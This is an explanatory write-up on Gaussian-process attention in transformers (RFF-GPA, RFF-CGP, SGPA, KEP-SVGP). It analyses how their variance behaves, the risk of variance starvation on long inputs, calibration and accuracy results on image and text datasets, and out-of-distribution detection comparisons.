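For each pass, the network draws new frequencies from a Gaussian whose mean and spread it learns. A more flexible distribution typically reverted to this simpler one during training and made training less stable.

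### Uncertainty relative to the other tokens

The training set affects this variance only through the learned parameters, so after training, an exact copy of a training image doesn't get a lower variance just because it was in the training set. The same patch of blue sky can have a low variance in a picture full of sky and a higher one in a picture of a forest. Further conclusions follow from the formulas, but no experiment has tested them.

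RFF-GPA uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so every test input is also a training input. In that case the variance formula simplifies to

variance of a token = s² × the weight of the token's own value in its output

If a token is unlike all the others, they contribute almost nothing to its output, so its own value has a weight of 1/(1 + s²) and its variance is s²/(1 + s²), the maximum possible. With s² = 0.1, no token's variance exceeds 0.091, whereas in an ordinary GP an input far from the data has a variance close to 1. If r tokens are identical and unlike the rest, the variance of each is only s²/(r + s²).

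The table applies this to an image of 256 patches with s² = 0.1. For the random features, it gives the average over all patches.

| Image | Variance, exact kernel | Variance, 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| All patches identical | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 16 groups of 16 identical patches | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| All patches unlike one another | 0.091 | 0.024 |

A blank image resembles the first row, although its patches would not be quite identical because transformers add information about each patch's position. Random static resembles the last row. Both are unlike any photograph, but a photograph with some repeated textures would fall between them. An entirely novel input can therefore have a higher or lower variance than a familiar one.

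A novel input can also have exactly the same variance as a familiar one. The kernel depends only on differences between vectors, so if the novel input shifts all queries and keys by the same amount, no kernel value changes.

In later layers, the learned weights might spread out the tokens of novel inputs more than those of familiar ones, which would raise the variance. But the training objective only rewards correct labels on the training data, so it doesn't require this. The noise variance s² also affects how much the tokens mix. With the exact kernel and s² close to zero, each token's output is almost entirely its own value, so hardly any information passes between tokens. The network may therefore learn a larger s² to mix them, which raises the variance for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

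The last row of the table shows variance starvation that depends on the number of tokens in one input rather than the number of training examples. The calculation starts again with each image, so 50,000 training images do not use up the features, but a single long input can. If all tokens are unlike one another, the average variance with 64 features falls from 0.024 for 256 tokens to 0.012 for 512 and 0.0016 for 4,096, while the exact kernel gives 0.091 in every case. A long document could therefore get a lower variance than an equally novel short one. This would affect the inputs on which the method saves the most computation.

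One experiment in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* agrees with this account. The researchers added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, first on the bird and then in the background. Both times, the variance in the final layer rose mainly around the altered patches, and the network still recognised a bird. Noise makes a patch unlike its surroundings, so a variance measured relative to the context should increase there. The experiment does not show what happens when the whole image is unfamiliar but its patches are consistent with one another.

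### Separate queries and keys

Ordinary transformers use different matrices for queries and keys because the relation between two tokens need not be symmetric. For example, interpreting a pronoun may require information from the name it refers to, but not the reverse. The kernel in RFF-GPA does not allow this asymmetry, so the researchers also built RFF-CGP, which performs two GP regressions in a row. The first uses the keys and values to predict the outputs at a third set of points. The second uses these predictions as observations to predict the outputs at the queries.

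RFF-CGP calculates the variance relative to the third set of points. A query need not coincide with any of them, so the variance is no longer limited to s²/(1 + s²) and can approach 1. Unusual tokens could therefore produce a larger variance, but whether novel inputs do so depends on where training has placed the points and the queries.

### Accuracy, calibration and running time

The researchers trained small transformers with five layers and four heads on three image datasets and three text datasets, using 64 features per head. They compared the two versions with a plain transformer, with SNGP and with sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), an earlier method based on inducing points. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C, here with 19 types of corruption. The table includes one text task, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and the most severe level of corruption:

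| Model | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | Newsgroups, accuracy | Newsgroups, ECE | Most corrupted, accuracy | Most corrupted, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 71.5% | 0.065 | 65.4% | 0.158 | 50.3% | 0.209 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 0.063 | 68.0% | 0.156 | 50.8% | 0.207 |
| SGPA | 66.5% | 0.025 | 68.0% | 0.134 | 44.1% | 0.161 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7% | 0.066 | 65.1% | 0.137 | 49.0% | 0.197 |
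| RFF-GPA | 75.9% | 0.046 | 68.2% | 0.130 | 51.4% | 0.160 |

RFF-GPA was the most accurate on all three image datasets. SGPA was about as well calibrated on the most corrupted images, but seven percentage points less accurate. RFF-CGP did best on two other text tasks, detecting biased news and classifying the sentiment of film reviews, although some of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

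RFF-GPA's lead over SNGP in accuracy shrinks from 3.2 points on clean images to 0.6 on the most corrupted ones. It is also still overconfident on those images. Its accuracy is 51% and its ECE is 0.160, so its average confidence could be as high as 67%.

The better calibration may come from averaging rather than from the variance formula. On the corrupted images, the GP attention models averaged ten random passes per image, while the plain transformer and SNGP used one. Averaging over random draws lowers confidence by itself, and RFF-GPA draws new frequencies as well as new outputs. A fairer comparison would include RFF-GPA with its variance set to zero, or dropout with ten passes. The researchers did test dropout on clean data, where its ECE for film reviews was 0.107, nearly the same as RFF-GPA's 0.105. They did not vary the number of features, so the effect of variance starvation on these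 results is unknown.

The timing test used 32 features per head and inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. The time per training step grew linearly with input length for both random-feature versions and quadratically for ordinary attention. SGPA ran out of memory beyond 1,024 tokens on a 24 GB graphics card.

Before RFF-GPA, *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) had already achieved linear complexity in GP attention with KEP-SVGP. On film reviews, one pass through the training data took 32 seconds with KEP-SVGP, 1,662 with SGPA and 17 with a plain transformer. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* does not compare RFF-GPA with KEP-SVGP.

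### Novelty detection with other GP attention

KEP-SVGP also allows queries and keys to differ. It summarises the attention matrix by its main left and right singular vectors and builds one sparse GP on each set. Chen and colleagues drop the variance that these summaries do not explain, which saves computation, because attention matrices are often close to low-rank. In variational Fourier features, the corresponding part keeps the variance high far from the data.

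Unlike RFF-GPA, KEP-SVGP and SGPA have been tested on OOD detection. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) retested KEP-SVGP and also tested SGPA. The table gives the AUROCs from both studies for seven-layer transformers trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Study | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
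|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Plain transformer | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Chen and colleagues | KEP-SVGP, last layer | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.915 |
| Dao and colleagues | Plain transformer | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| Dao and colleagues | KEP-SVGP, last layer | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.856 |
| Dao and colleagues | KEP-SVGP, all layers | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| Dao and colleagues | SGPA | 0.616 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

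GP attention did not reliably improve detection in either study. Dao and colleagues' results are noisy, with a standard error of 0.19 for last-layer KEP-SVGP on SVHN. Their figures for the plain transformer are also identical to those for dropout in every column, which suggests a copying error. But the plain transformer's AUROC on SVHN is close to what Chen and colleagues found, and SGPA's is far below both.

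SGPA had the best calibration on familiar images of all the methods Dao and colleagues tested. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.019, compared with 0.125 for the plain transformer, although its accuracy was eight points lower. But SGPA also had the worst AUROC on all three sets of novel images, so a low ECE is weak evidence that RFF-GPA would detect novel images.

Dao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way GP attention layers are combined. Each layer has its own GP, with ordinary deterministic layers in between, and this arrangement loses the correlations between layers that the network learned in training. They therefore trained a single probabilistic model to imitate the whole sequence of layers. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.883 to 0.921 for a transformer with KEP-SVGP in its last two layers. For the plain transformer, it lowered the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.832, a difference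 well within the variation between runs.

Dao and colleagues calculated their novelty scores from the class probabilities, so even these tests do not isolate the variance inside the attention layers. A direct test of RFF-GPA could use that variance, averaged over the tokens in each layer, as the novelty score. The test inputs should include blank images and long, repetitive texts, because the formulas predict a low variance for them however unfamiliar they are.
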